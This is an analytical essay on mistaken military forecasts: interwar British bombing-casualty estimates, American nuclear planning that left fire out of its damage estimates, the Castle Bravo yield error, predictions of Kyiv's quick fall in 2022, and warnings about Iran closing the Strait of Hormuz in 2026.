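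The worst predictions were about bombing's psychological effects. A committee on air-raid precautions concluded in 1924 that the effect on morale would be out of all proportion to the physical damage. Winston Churchill told Parliament in 1934 that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London. Before the Munich crisis of September 1938, London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 regular troops to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations. That October, eighteen psychiatrists and other mental health experts told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's estimates, this meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in six months.

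The predicted psychiatric casualties did not appear. Titmuss found in *Argument of Strain* that fewer patients with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics during the raids of 1940–41. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its 1934–38 average. In a sample of more than 28,000 psychiatric cases from 1940 to 1942, doctors connected only about 3% with air raids. More people left Greater London around the outbreak of war, when there was no bombing (1.44 million), than in the year that included the Blitz (914,000).

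Clinic attendance is an imperfect measure of fear, since frightened people may stay at home. Burney (2012), in *War on fear*, notes that some historians think people did panic and the authorities ignored it, while others think people suffered less spectacular psychological injuries. Neither view supports the prediction of millions of acute cases. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona had already told the Ministry of Health that the Spanish civil war had produced no marked increase in acute neuroses, and that hysteria was very rare.

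### Why the estimates were too high

Much of the overestimate came from a lack of data. The British had little to go on except sixteen night raids on one city by a few slow aircraft. They could have learned more by experiment, but the government would not pay for research into the effects of high-explosive and incendiary bombs. It did pay for research into gas, and so knew most about a weapon that the Germans never used against British cities. Experience eventually corrected the multiplier, which stayed at fifty or more until 1940.

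The RAF was a young service whose independence was insecure in the early 1920s, and the more terrible bombing seemed, the stronger the case for an air force large enough to deter it. Biddle (2002) argues in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* that airmen's organisational interests and a particular reading of the First World War shaped British and American ideas about bombing between the wars. The RAF overrated its own bombers as well as Germany's. In 1941 the Butt Report, which Biddle calls the first rigorous evaluation of Bomber Command's wartime performance, found that on any given night only about one crew in five dropped its bombs within five miles of the target. Sincere belief probably played a large part in these overestimates, because an air force deliberately exaggerating a foreign threat to win money would have had less reason to deceive itself about its own accuracy.

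People with no stake in the RAF's budget also reached high figures. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had watched air raids in Spain, thought the government's precautions inadequate, and complained that it had not asked him about what he saw there. In *A.R.P.*, Haldane (1938) rejected the idea that a single raid could wipe out London, and calculated that explosive bombs were perhaps fifty times as deadly as gas. Yet he estimated that explosives would cause 40 casualties per ton based on the 1917–18 raids on England, or about 100 based on Barcelona. He used the same scant evidence as the Air Staff and reached similar figures.

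Interests may better explain why the forecast survived than how it began. Airminded's *Strategy Without Slide-Rule*, a review of a book on British air strategy, reports that members of Parliament debating the RAF's budget between 1919 and 1931 almost universally accepted the theory of the knock-out blow, and that the occasional sceptic had little effect. Some members concluded that Britain needed disarmament and others that it needed more bombers. Both sides could use the exaggerated forecast to support their case, so neither had much reason to check it.

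Fear of Germany raised the estimated bomb tonnage more than it raised the multiplier for casualties per ton, which was set nine years before Hitler took power. Titmuss suggests that the world paid "too much homage to the strength and ability of dictatorships".

He also defends the officials, arguing that their duty was to consider the worst that might happen. This is fair, since a worst case is not a forecast and the experts who produced the figures knew how speculative they were. But the figures lost their qualifications as they passed from the Air Staff to the ministries. By the start of 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence expected Germany to attempt a knock-out blow in any future war.

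### Did the precautions defeat the forecast?

A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Britain built shelters, moved children out of the cities and issued gas masks because officials expected air raids to kill huge numbers of people. Spending on air-raid precautions rose from £9.5 million in 1937–38 to £51 million in 1939–40, according to the National Archives' *Extract from War Cabinet Minutes concerning civil defence, November 1939*. If these measures saved several hundred thousand lives, the forecast may have been sound when officials made it.

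The official casualty estimates covered only high explosive, so the absence of gas doesn't explain any of the gap. Shelters explain some of it. A survey of several south London boroughs raided in December 1940 found that only about half the people with a shelter close by used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if everyone had, the number killed and seriously injured by 250 kg bombs would have halved. If that estimate is right, people in shelters ran about a third of the risk of people outside them. About four Londoners in ten were sleeping in some kind of shelter that November. At that ratio of risk, if none had, casualties would have been about 36% higher, or 20 to 27 per ton instead of 15 to 20.

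Adding back the 17% of Greater London's population who left around the outbreak of war raises the range slightly, to about 25 to 33. This overstates the effect of evacuation, because many had returned before the bombing began. On these rough figures, shelters and evacuation account for about a third of the gap between the real rate and fifty, and the faults in the 1917–18 data account for about another third.

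Britain also had a year to prepare between the outbreak of war and the Blitz. According to Airminded, a sudden, massive attack in September 1939 could have been much worse than the Blitz, though it probably would not have knocked Britain out of the war. But Airminded adds that Germany lacked the forces for such an attack and was busy in Poland. The delay was therefore not due to British shelters.

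Another defence of the forecast is that bombing killed far more people elsewhere. *The Bombing War* (Stephenson, 2013), a review of Richard Overy's history, gives a death toll of 353,000 for Germany. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air campaigns, put the toll in Japan at about 330,000 in nine months, including the victims of the two atomic bombs. On the night of 9 March 1945, American aircraft dropped 1,667 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries, on Tokyo and caused about 185,000 casualties, or 111 per ton, more than twice the figure British officials had used.

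The Tokyo raid shows that the multiplier was physically possible, but that raid was an extreme case. Five weeks later the Americans dropped 2,120 tons on the same city and killed 2,459 people, according to *Perdition*, an article on the later raid. That is just over one death per ton, compared with the nearly seventeen the Air Staff had assumed.

The national death tolls took far more bombs than British officials had in mind. The Allies dropped 1.36 million tons within Germany's borders, nearly forty times the weight the Committee had assumed for a sixty-day attack on Britain, and killed a little over half as many people as it had expected that attack to kill. A 1937 forecast that bombing might one day kill hundreds of thousands of people in a single country would have been right, but British officials were wrong to expect the German air force of 1939 to do it in two months.

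### The crisis of 1938

Overestimating the danger did harm. The blackout, which began before any bombing, made streets and stairs more dangerous, and between 1939 and 1941 about 4,500 more people over 65 died in accidents than would have died at peacetime rates. Titmuss thinks the blackout alone probably caused the initial rise in 1939. The fear of bombing also affected how Britain armed itself. Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), a review of a book by the historian Uri Bialer, reports that the government put the RAF's needs before the army's. Even the army was to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on the force it would send to the Continent. Some of this money was well spent, since Britain's air defences proved valuable in 1940.

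The most serious charge is that fear of air attack contributed to appeasement in the Munich crisis, when Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Bialer argues that years of warnings had left ministers preoccupied with air attack beyond rational reflection, and that this constrained their foreign policy. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* calls simple fear an important element in appeasement. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler.

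Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Minister, had reasons besides fear of bombing for giving way. He hated war, and he thought it impossible to ask Britons to die to stop the Sudeten Germans from leaving Czechoslovakia. He might have made the same choice with an accurate forecast. But his estimate was 600,000 British dead within two months, and any minister who believed it would have preferred almost any settlement with Germany to war.

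## American nuclear planning: fire left out of the damage estimates

American planners underestimated the damage nuclear weapons would do, whereas British officials before 1940 had greatly overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would hurt. For more than half a century, the American planners calculated blast damage but left out the fires a weapon would start. They did this even though American aircraft had attacked Tokyo with incendiaries in March 1945 and the atomic bomb that hit Hiroshima that August had caused a firestorm.

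Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, set out to explain the omission. According to CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, her research centre's summary of her book of that name, the US government underestimated the damage its weapons would do and so built far more warheads than its war plans needed. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) reports that a 1990 study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency estimated that fire damage would reach two to five times as far as blast damage. Because area grows with the square of the radius, fire would then damage four to twenty-five times the area. Eden's own "very conservative estimate" was that fire doubles the damage.

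### Blast and fire from a single weapon

About half the energy of a nuclear explosion goes into a shock wave and about a third into heat and light. Engineers measure the shock wave in pounds per square inch (psi) of overpressure, which is the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure. Just over 5 psi brings down a wooden house, and 10 to 12 psi probably destroys most buildings. The heat lights fires over a wide area almost simultaneously. If enough of them merge, the rising hot air pulls in wind from every side, creating a firestorm, or mass fire.

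Eden's example is a weapon of 300 kilotons, twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles. These areas correspond to circles with radii of about 3.5 and 4.5 miles, or 5.6 and 7.3 kilometres. (Burr gives the larger radius as 6.4 miles, but a circle of that size would cover 129 square miles, so this is probably a misprint for 4.6.)

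*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, gives a formula for the blast radius. A one-kiloton weapon produces 20 psi, enough to heavily damage structures, up to 280 metres away if it explodes at the height that maximises this distance. The distance grows with the cube root of the yield, so for a 300-kiloton weapon it is about 6.7 times as far, or about 1.9 kilometres. On these figures, fire reaches three to four times as far as heavy blast damage and covers nine to fifteen times the area.

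The ratio depends on what counts as destruction. If a planner required only 5 psi, the blast circle would be much larger, and the area destroyed by fire would exceed it by less. The ratio also depends on the target, since fire does little to a missile silo. But a planner who had to destroy a city of 100 square kilometres and required 20 psi throughout would need at least nine of these weapons based on blast alone, and only one based on Eden's lower estimate for fire.

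### How blast became the only measure

Eden explains the omission of fire mainly by what she calls an organisational frame, the way an organisation defines its problems and so decides which knowledge to build. In *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006), she traces such frames to an organisation's history and goals, which determine whom it recruits. The US Air Force had inherited a doctrine of precision bombing, or attacking particular targets such as factories. Its planners therefore wanted to know whether a bomb would knock down a given structure.

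The research focused on blast from the start. The physicist Harold Brode, who spent decades studying blast, recalls in *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005) that the official survey of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast damage. The surveyors expressed annoyance several times that fire had made this harder. Civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shocks then helped develop the targeting methods, but no comparable experts on fire took part. By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage to different targets with considerable accuracy.

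Nuclear tests widened the gap between what planners knew about blast and what they knew about fire. Before a test in Nevada on 17 March 1953, the testers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could watch the blast destroy it. The test produced good data about blast and very little about fire. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, add that blast research received "healthy funding" because blast seemed easier to calculate, requiring less detail about the target. After years of such work, planners could predict blast but not fire. They attributed this to the nature of fire, although it was partly a result of what they had chosen to study.

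Eden looked for signs that officers left fire out because they found it too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would, and found none. But their habit of counting targets did keep them from addressing some questions. When officers at one briefing presented the war plan as percentages of enemy targets destroyed, someone asked how many people it would kill. The briefer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and continued.

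### Officials who objected

Some people in government had seen the problem early. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion, and their findings reached President Truman. In 1960 the military produced its first single plan for nuclear war, and three senior officials complained that it ignored fire: Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, the President's science adviser George Kistiakowsky, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy. Gates's office warned that counting only blast might be inflating the number of weapons required. Burke wrote that there would certainly be many firestorms beyond the area of blast damage. He also observed that the wrecked facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard of destruction.

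The administration was about to leave office, and nothing changed. In June 1961 the targeting staff answered that firestorms "may or may not occur", because the spread of fire depended on too many conditions. Their main evidence was Nagasaki, which they said had not had a firestorm. Eden, following the physicist Theodore Postol, maintains that it did, and that the sloping valley drew the fire uphill like a chimney.

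Top government officials therefore had access to the knowledge, which suggests that doctrine, rather than ignorance, kept fire out of the estimates. Incentives are a rival explanation, because a service that wants more weapons gains if each one appears to do less damage, just as Britain's air force had gained from making bombs seem more terrible. A summary of *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) states that by ignoring fire, planners "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary". An episode from 1957 is also suspicious. Captain John Morse, an adviser to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had found that smaller weapons would suffice if planners counted all their effects, and that the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

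Yet Eden's letter answering a critic, *Book Review on Fire* (Eden, 2005), rejects the idea that organisational interests explain the omission. The later history mostly supports her, because planners still left fire out in the 1990s, when the Cold War was over and the case for a larger arsenal had weakened. Interests may have helped protect the blast-only method in the 1950s, but they don't explain why it lasted so long.

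### The attempt to add fire

By the late 1970s Brode had started studying fire. In 1983 he and a colleague, Richard Small, argued that a nuclear explosion is certain to start a very large number of fires at once. Sceptics modelled how fire spreads from place to place, which depends on many local details, whereas Brode's group modelled the burning area as a whole. He and Small concluded that forecasts of fire damage could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions". With money from the Defense Nuclear Agency, the group developed a method for including both blast and fire damage in the war plans.

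They nearly succeeded, but in the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the targeting staff, cancelled further research. Colley doubted that anyone could predict fire and saw no need to try. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said, meaning that it would only make things worse for the enemy.

This reasoning makes sense for an attacker who must be sure of destroying a target and so counts only the damage that is certain. The blast estimate was a cautious planning assumption about the least a weapon would do. It became misleading when officials used it to decide how many weapons to build or to judge how many people would die. In 1957, for instance, an official told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that a successful attack would cause Russian casualties "in the tens of millions". The official had judged the destruction by overpressure, and fire would have raised the toll.

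Official interest in fire later revived. In 2000, Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fires for the Pentagon, now among the papers held by the Nautilus Institute. But Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the Defense Department's existing assessments cover only the immediate effects useful for military operations, such as blast and local fallout.

### Could anyone have calculated the fires?

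The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) reviewed Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*, harshly in *Physics Today*. He pointed out that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires during the early Cold War, because the methods did not appear until the 1980s. He saw the planners as people working in secrecy and under pressure, in an agency with the usual inertia, and accused Eden of inventing a conspiracy. He also objected that she had used a ground-level explosion, which weakens the blast, and noted that blast had destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire had.

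Eden replied that she had described an explosion at 1,500 feet and had argued against any conspiracy. She was right about the height, though planners attacking a whole city would probably choose a higher one. The comparison above uses the height most favorable to blast, and fire still reaches about three times as far as 20 psi of blast pressure. Hiroshima is also a weak guide to the effects of larger bombs. Zimmerman himself wrote that weapons above about 100 kilotons are mainly useful for starting fires, and that the physicist Hans Bethe had said so before anyone designed a hydrogen bomb.

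Zimmerman's point about the missing calculations is the strongest objection, since planners could hardly have used a method that did not exist. But it doesn't explain why nobody had developed one, which is the question Eden was trying to answer. Brode thought that early targeting might have been different if researchers had put as much effort into fire as into blast. That is plausible, but Brode was defending his own life's work, and more research might have shown only that fires were hard to predict.

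Eden has acknowledged a related weakness. Experts still disagreed about the physics when she wrote, and she treated Postol and Brode as correct because their reasoning had persuaded her. She accepted that they might turn out to be wrong.

### What is still unknown about nuclear fires

The National Academies study gives some support to the planners who called fire unpredictable. It mainly examines how smoke from burning cities could affect the climate by blocking sunlight. Many climate studies assume that every nuclear explosion would cause a mass fire, which the Academies consider unlikely. They cite four conditions for a firestorm: at least 40 kilograms of burnable material per square metre, half the buildings in the area on fire at once, a wind below 3.6 metres per second, and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres.

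Many American cities might fail the first condition. One survey put their average at 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, though industrial districts had about 44. However, the threshold comes from Hiroshima, which had an estimated 39 kilograms, and firestorms might form with less. The second condition is also hard to meet. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimates that about 10% of buildings would have a serious fire where the overpressure was 5 psi, so those fires would have to spread before half the buildings were burning. Even without a firestorm, separate fires can merge into a moving front, as they did in Tokyo, and this requires less specific conditions.

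Researchers do not know how many fires would start from the heat and how many from broken gas lines and damaged equipment. The shock wave arrives after the flash and may blow some fires out, or it may leave smouldering rubble that flares up later. Nobody has established how collapsed buildings burn compared with standing ones, or whether a second explosion nearby would put out the first one's fires or intensify them. The National Academies add that fires in older cities may not show how modern ones would burn, and that it is unknown how much modern firefighting would help after a nuclear attack.

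This uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range for fire damage, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it will be zero. Suppose there is an even chance of a mass fire, and that it would reach three times as far as the blast. The expected area of destruction is then five times the area of the blast alone. A planner who needs certainty can use the smaller figure, but anyone estimating the harm from a nuclear war should use the larger one.

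### Castle Bravo

The United States also underestimated the yield of its Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, though for a different reason. It exploded the bomb on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, more than twice either figure and the largest of any American test.

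The designers' calculation was competent but left out an important reaction. The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers were counting on to produce tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute little. But the explosion's neutrons also split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains. So the bomb had much more fusion fuel than its designers had allowed for.

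Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached several inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive radiation. The Americans evacuated three atolls. The fallout also hit American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The unexpected yield was probably not the main cause of this disaster, although it is the usual explanation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history of the test, argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of the cloud do not depend strongly on the size of the bomb. A 7-megaton test at Bikini the following month produced a similar cloud. Kunkle was not disinterested, since he worked for Los Alamos, which designed the Bravo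 bomb, but their account is unflattering to the people who ran the test.

The planners had drawn the wrong lesson from a single earlier test. Before Mike, the first test of this size, in November 1952, they knew almost nothing about fallout from such explosions, so they took extreme care. They moved the population of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship and even considered whether the explosion might cause a tsunami or cool the Earth. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, yet monitors found puzzlingly little fallout. Partly because of this result, and partly because budgets were tight, the planners decided to avoid evacuations for the 1954 tests if they could. On the night before Bravo, they judged that no fallout should reach the nearest inhabited atolls.

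Eleven days before the test, Los Alamos told the task force to allow for an explosion of up to 15 megatons in its safety planning. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already chosen an even higher limit and told his staff to use it when setting aircraft distances and other safety measures. He was allowing for model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong. Kunkle and Ristvet think he may have prevented deaths.

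### Neglect and ignorance

Burke and Kistiakowsky could tell the targeting staff about fire in 1960, but if nobody knew how lithium-7 would behave, nobody could have warned the designers of Bravo. An organisation can correct its neglect of a known effect by listening to its critics and estimating, even roughly, what it has left out. When the effect is unknown, the best it can do is experiment and leave a wide margin for error.

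Leaving out a kind of damage can only lower an estimate of total damage, so fifty years of blast-only planning biased its estimates downward, while a gap in the physics of a bomb could make its yield higher or lower than expected. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, scientists' predictions ranged from nothing to 45 kilotons, and the result was 21. Fears about unfamiliar effects can also be exaggerated. In the early 1980s, some writers warned that a nuclear war might end human life by destroying the ozone layer. That fear faded as arsenals shrank and scientists accepted observations that contradicted it.

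Institutions can also neglect a danger after they learn about it. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Some street lights went out in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away, because the explosion had produced an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electrical equipment. The effect surprised the testers, but physicists had explained it satisfactorily within a few years. The armed forces then spent two decades learning to protect their most important equipment. Frankel and colleagues report that planners still left the pulse, like fire, out of their damage estimates because it was hard to quantify, and that nobody made a comparable effort to study its effects on civilian power grids.

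## Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026: two recent wars that did not go as planned

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many Western analysts expected it to take the capital, Kyiv, within days, but it never took the city. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran soon stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a channel that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. American officials had predicted that response for decades, yet their government seemed unready for it. Both wars lasted far longer than the leaders who started them had expected.

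### Forecasts of Kyiv's fall

Western intelligence agencies detected Russia's preparations from late 2021, and their governments made the warnings public. The agencies were much less accurate about what would happen after the invasion. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, by the military historians Cohen and O'Brien (2024), examined 181 pieces of unclassified research and commentary, mostly from think tanks and major news outlets, and found a remarkable consensus that Russia would win quickly. Between ten and twenty analysts dominated the discussion, and governments regularly asked them for briefings.

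The forecasts below come from that collection. They include statements by analysts in The New York Times, the Financial Times and NBC News, an article in The Economist, and one by researchers at CSIS, the Washington think tank that later published Cohen and O'Brien's study.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2021 | CSIS researchers | Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv within hours |
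| 9 December 2021 | Analyst in The New York Times | Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east in 30 to 40 minutes |
| 30 December 2021 | Analyst in the Financial Times | Russia could overrun Ukraine's army in weeks |
| 29 January 2022 | The Economist | Russia could perhaps reach Kyiv as easily as US forces reached Baghdad in 2003 |
| 10 February 2022 | Analyst on NBC News | Russia could disorient Ukraine so badly that the conflict would be over in about a day |
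| About 10 February 2022 | General Mark Milley, the top US military officer | Kyiv could fall within 72 hours |

Most of these forecasters described what Russia could do and gave no probability, so nobody can score their forecasts strictly. The statement that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours is compatible with a 5% or a 95% chance. But listeners took such statements as predictions. On 12 May 2022 Senator Angus King said to General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, that senators had been told explicitly that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier answered that the intelligence agencies had done a great job, meaning that they had predicted the invasion.

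Russian forces retreated from Kyiv after a few weeks. Ukraine later drove them back from much of the area around Kharkiv, its second-largest city, and retook the southern city of Kherson. Russia still made large gains. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) reports that it held 27% of Ukraine at the peak and 18% in October 2024. The article's author, the political scientist Peter Rutland, thought historians would call the war a Russian victory if it ended then. The war continued, and in April and May 2026 Russia lost a net 400 square kilometres.

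### Why analysts expected a quick victory

Many assessments began with a count of soldiers and equipment, usually from *The Military Balance*, a yearly reference work. Russia had 900,000 active-duty troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. Its more than fourfold advantage in troops exceeded the three-to-one ratio that an old rule of thumb says an attacker needs. But Russia had only about 175,000 troops on the border at the end of 2021, fewer than Ukraine had on active duty, and they would have to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. The national totals were therefore a poor guide to the coming battle. This doesn't mean Russia was bound to fail, since an attacker can concentrate its troops and many of Ukraine's were not combat soldiers.

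Analysts also believed that reforms begun in 2008 had transformed the Russian army. It had new aircraft and missiles, more professional soldiers and recent experience of war in Syria. According to a January 2022 commentary from the research organisation RAND, 92% of Russian air force pilots had recent combat experience there, but they had little experience of flying through hostile air defences, which they would have to do in Ukraine. They failed to suppress those defences, and Ukrainian troops could still move and fight. The war in Syria had prepared Russian forces poorly for Ukraine, just as colonial campaigns had prepared European armies poorly for the First World War.

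The analysts said much less about things that are hard to count. They seldom discussed Russian logistics, which failed in many ways during the invasion. They often mentioned corruption as a weakness of Ukraine, but hardly ever as a weakness of the Russian army.

In a foreword to the study, the historian Hew Strachan argues that analysts expected a short war partly because they imagined Russia fighting as the United States had in Iraq in 2003, with a devastating air attack and then a fast advance on the capital. They expected a guerrilla war to follow once the Ukrainian army had lost. Hardly anyone considered that Ukraine might combine guerrilla methods with conventional defence from the first day.

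Strachan lists the "short-war illusion" first among the mistaken assumptions, although he agrees with recent historians that many staff planners before 1914 did not share it.

Few of the analysts knew much about Ukraine. Most specialised in the Russian military, and the major think tanks had published fewer than five reports that looked at a possible war from the Ukrainian side. Western governments had better information, though, because American, British and Canadian soldiers had been training the Ukrainian army for years. Some of the commentators most optimistic about Ukraine's chances had served as trainers or advisers. Britain filed its trainers' reports separately, as records of defence cooperation, so they did not reach the people assessing the balance of forces. American nuclear planners had similarly neglected what other officials knew about fire.

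Cohen and O'Brien also blame incentives. Much of the research money came from the US Department of Defense, which gave analysts little reason to play down Russian strength. The field had shrunk after the Cold War, so young researchers depended on the approval of a few leading figures. Cohen and O'Brien think the analysts believed what they wrote, and that members of this small group reinforced one another's confidence.

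### Replies in the analysts' defence

Renz, a specialist in the Russian armed forces, gives the fullest reply in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), which answers earlier articles by Cohen and O'Brien that made the same charge. She argues that specialists were far from agreeing that Russia would win quickly, and that they seldom made predictions at all. Many had written about poor morale, corruption and weak logistics. In 2016 the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger.

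In Renz's account, politicians and pundits created the image of an unbeatable Russia. They had paid little attention to its army until it seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and then they overcorrected. The image was also useful to people who wanted Western governments to spend more on conventional forces. Specialists' caveats did not suit that argument, and few people in power heeded them.

Part of the disagreement comes from whom each side counts. Cohen and O'Brien include a great deal of comment in the news media, while Renz counts only people with language skills and a long record of research on the Russian military. But even some of her examples are mixed. Michael Kofman, an American specialist she cites, warned that the course of an invasion would be hard to predict after the first move. Two days before the invasion, he also co-wrote "Russia's Shock and Awe", which argued that Ukraine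 was too vast for its inferior army to defend effectively. The two views are compatible, because much of the caution Renz quotes was about whether Russia could gain anything lasting from a war. An analyst could doubt that and still expect Russia to win the opening battles.

A different defence is that Russia fought in a way no competent army would. Dougherty (2022), who had worked on strategy at the Pentagon, explains in *Strange Debacle* that analysts use an army's doctrine to predict its behaviour. Russian doctrine called for groups of about 800 troops that combined infantry, armour, artillery and air defence. In their worst defeats, Russian commanders instead sent small units forward without support. Russia also attacked across a huge area with no overall commander. Analysts knew that Russia's logistics were weak, but they assumed its leaders knew this too and would plan a smaller war.

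Cohen and O'Brien reject this defence. They find no evidence that Russia's generals objected to attacking in several directions at once, and argue that the supply problems and poor tactics would have hurt a better plan too. Before the invasion, analysts generally saw the wide spread of Russian forces as a strength because Ukraine could not defend everywhere, but many of them later called it a blunder.

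Dougherty's more persuasive point is that Pentagon analysts deliberately assume a capable enemy, because overestimating one wastes resources while underestimating one can lead to catastrophe. This assumption is sensible when preparing to fight Russia but much less so when deciding whether to arm Ukraine, because an exaggerated view of Russia makes the weapons look useless. Some analysts argued publicly that Western weapons would make no difference. Senator King suggested that the United States would have sent more help sooner if it had judged the two armies better, but Renz replies that this is difficult to verify.

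Renz and the political scientist Paul Poast, whom Rutland quotes, also maintain that wars are inherently hard to predict. If so, analysts should have given Ukraine a serious chance of holding Kyiv, and few did. It is therefore fairer to criticize them for overconfidence than for failing to foresee the result. Even that criticism is made with hindsight, and some critics think Cohen and O'Brien wanted to discredit opponents of aid to Ukraine.

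### Whose estimate was too low

The Russian government expected little resistance and reportedly assumed that it could quickly replace President Volodymyr Zelensky's government with a friendly one. Renz quotes a British specialist, Mark Galeotti, who had written in 2016 that Russian intelligence officers felt they had to sweeten their reports for President Vladimir Putin or risk dismissal. If he was right, this incentive led Moscow to expect smaller losses than it otherwise would have. By 2026, according to CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties, including as many as 450,000 deaths.

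Moscow and the Western analysts both overrated the Russian army and underrated Ukraine's. Moscow therefore underestimated how badly the invasion could go for Russia, and the analysts overestimated the danger that Russia would quickly conquer Ukraine.

By forecasting a short war, they also implicitly underestimated the bloodshed, because a war that ended in two weeks could hardly have caused 1.4 million Russian casualties. The same people overestimated Ukraine's risk of defeat and underestimated how long the war would last.

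Western institutions have both underestimated and overestimated Russia. In January 2014, weeks before the seizure of Crimea, the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?" and concluded that it mattered much less than it once had. Eight years later, American officials expected the Russian army to take Kyiv in days. Errors in both directions show that these institutions were inaccurate, but not that they were consistently biased in one direction.

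### Warnings about the Strait of Hormuz

American strategists began to worry about the Strait of Hormuz early in the Cold War, when the possible threat came from Moscow. Iran later threatened several times to close it. In *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, former officials said they had simulated wars with Iran many times, including in large Pentagon exercises, and had repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major American attack by closing the strait. "Every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait," said Dennis Ross, who served in the Obama White House.

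Warnings also came shortly before the war. In mid-February 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the military force that protects the regime, held a live-fire exercise named "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz". Days before the attack, President Donald Trump asked Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, whether it was the right move. According to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, Gabbard answered that Iran would probably move to close the strait and strike American forces and allies. She also warned that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring a more extreme government to power.

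People who were present at such meetings have reason to remember their warnings as clear and firm. Evidence from before the war is more reliable, and there is plenty of it. John Bolton, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, recalls that the strait was central to discussions of Iran at the time, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio discussed a possible closure on television in June 2025. Ewers and Tabatabai write in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that American planning for a conflict with Iran always included a closure. In 2020 they had warned that Iran was trying to depend less on the strait so that it could close it and suffer less than its enemies.

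The warnings were right that Iran would close the strait but partly wrong about how it would do it. Most analysts expected Iran to lay dozens or hundreds of mines, and because these would have stopped its own tankers too, they thought it would close the strait only as a last resort. Instead, Iran used few mines and threatened ships with drones and shore-based missiles. This let it choose which ships could pass, and it charged some of them tolls. Ships carrying Iranian oil kept sailing for weeks, until the United States imposed its own blockade in April.

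Experts also expected the armed groups Iran supports in other countries to do more of the fighting than they did. They thought Iran would spare Gulf states that it did not regard as involved, particularly Oman, but it attacked all six Gulf Arab monarchies on the first day.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, the best-known war game about a conflict in the Gulf, took place in the summer of 2002. The US military spent two years and $250 million preparing it. An American "Blue" force fought a "Red" enemy resembling Iran, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. This account follows Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*, an opinion essay that takes Van Riper's side.

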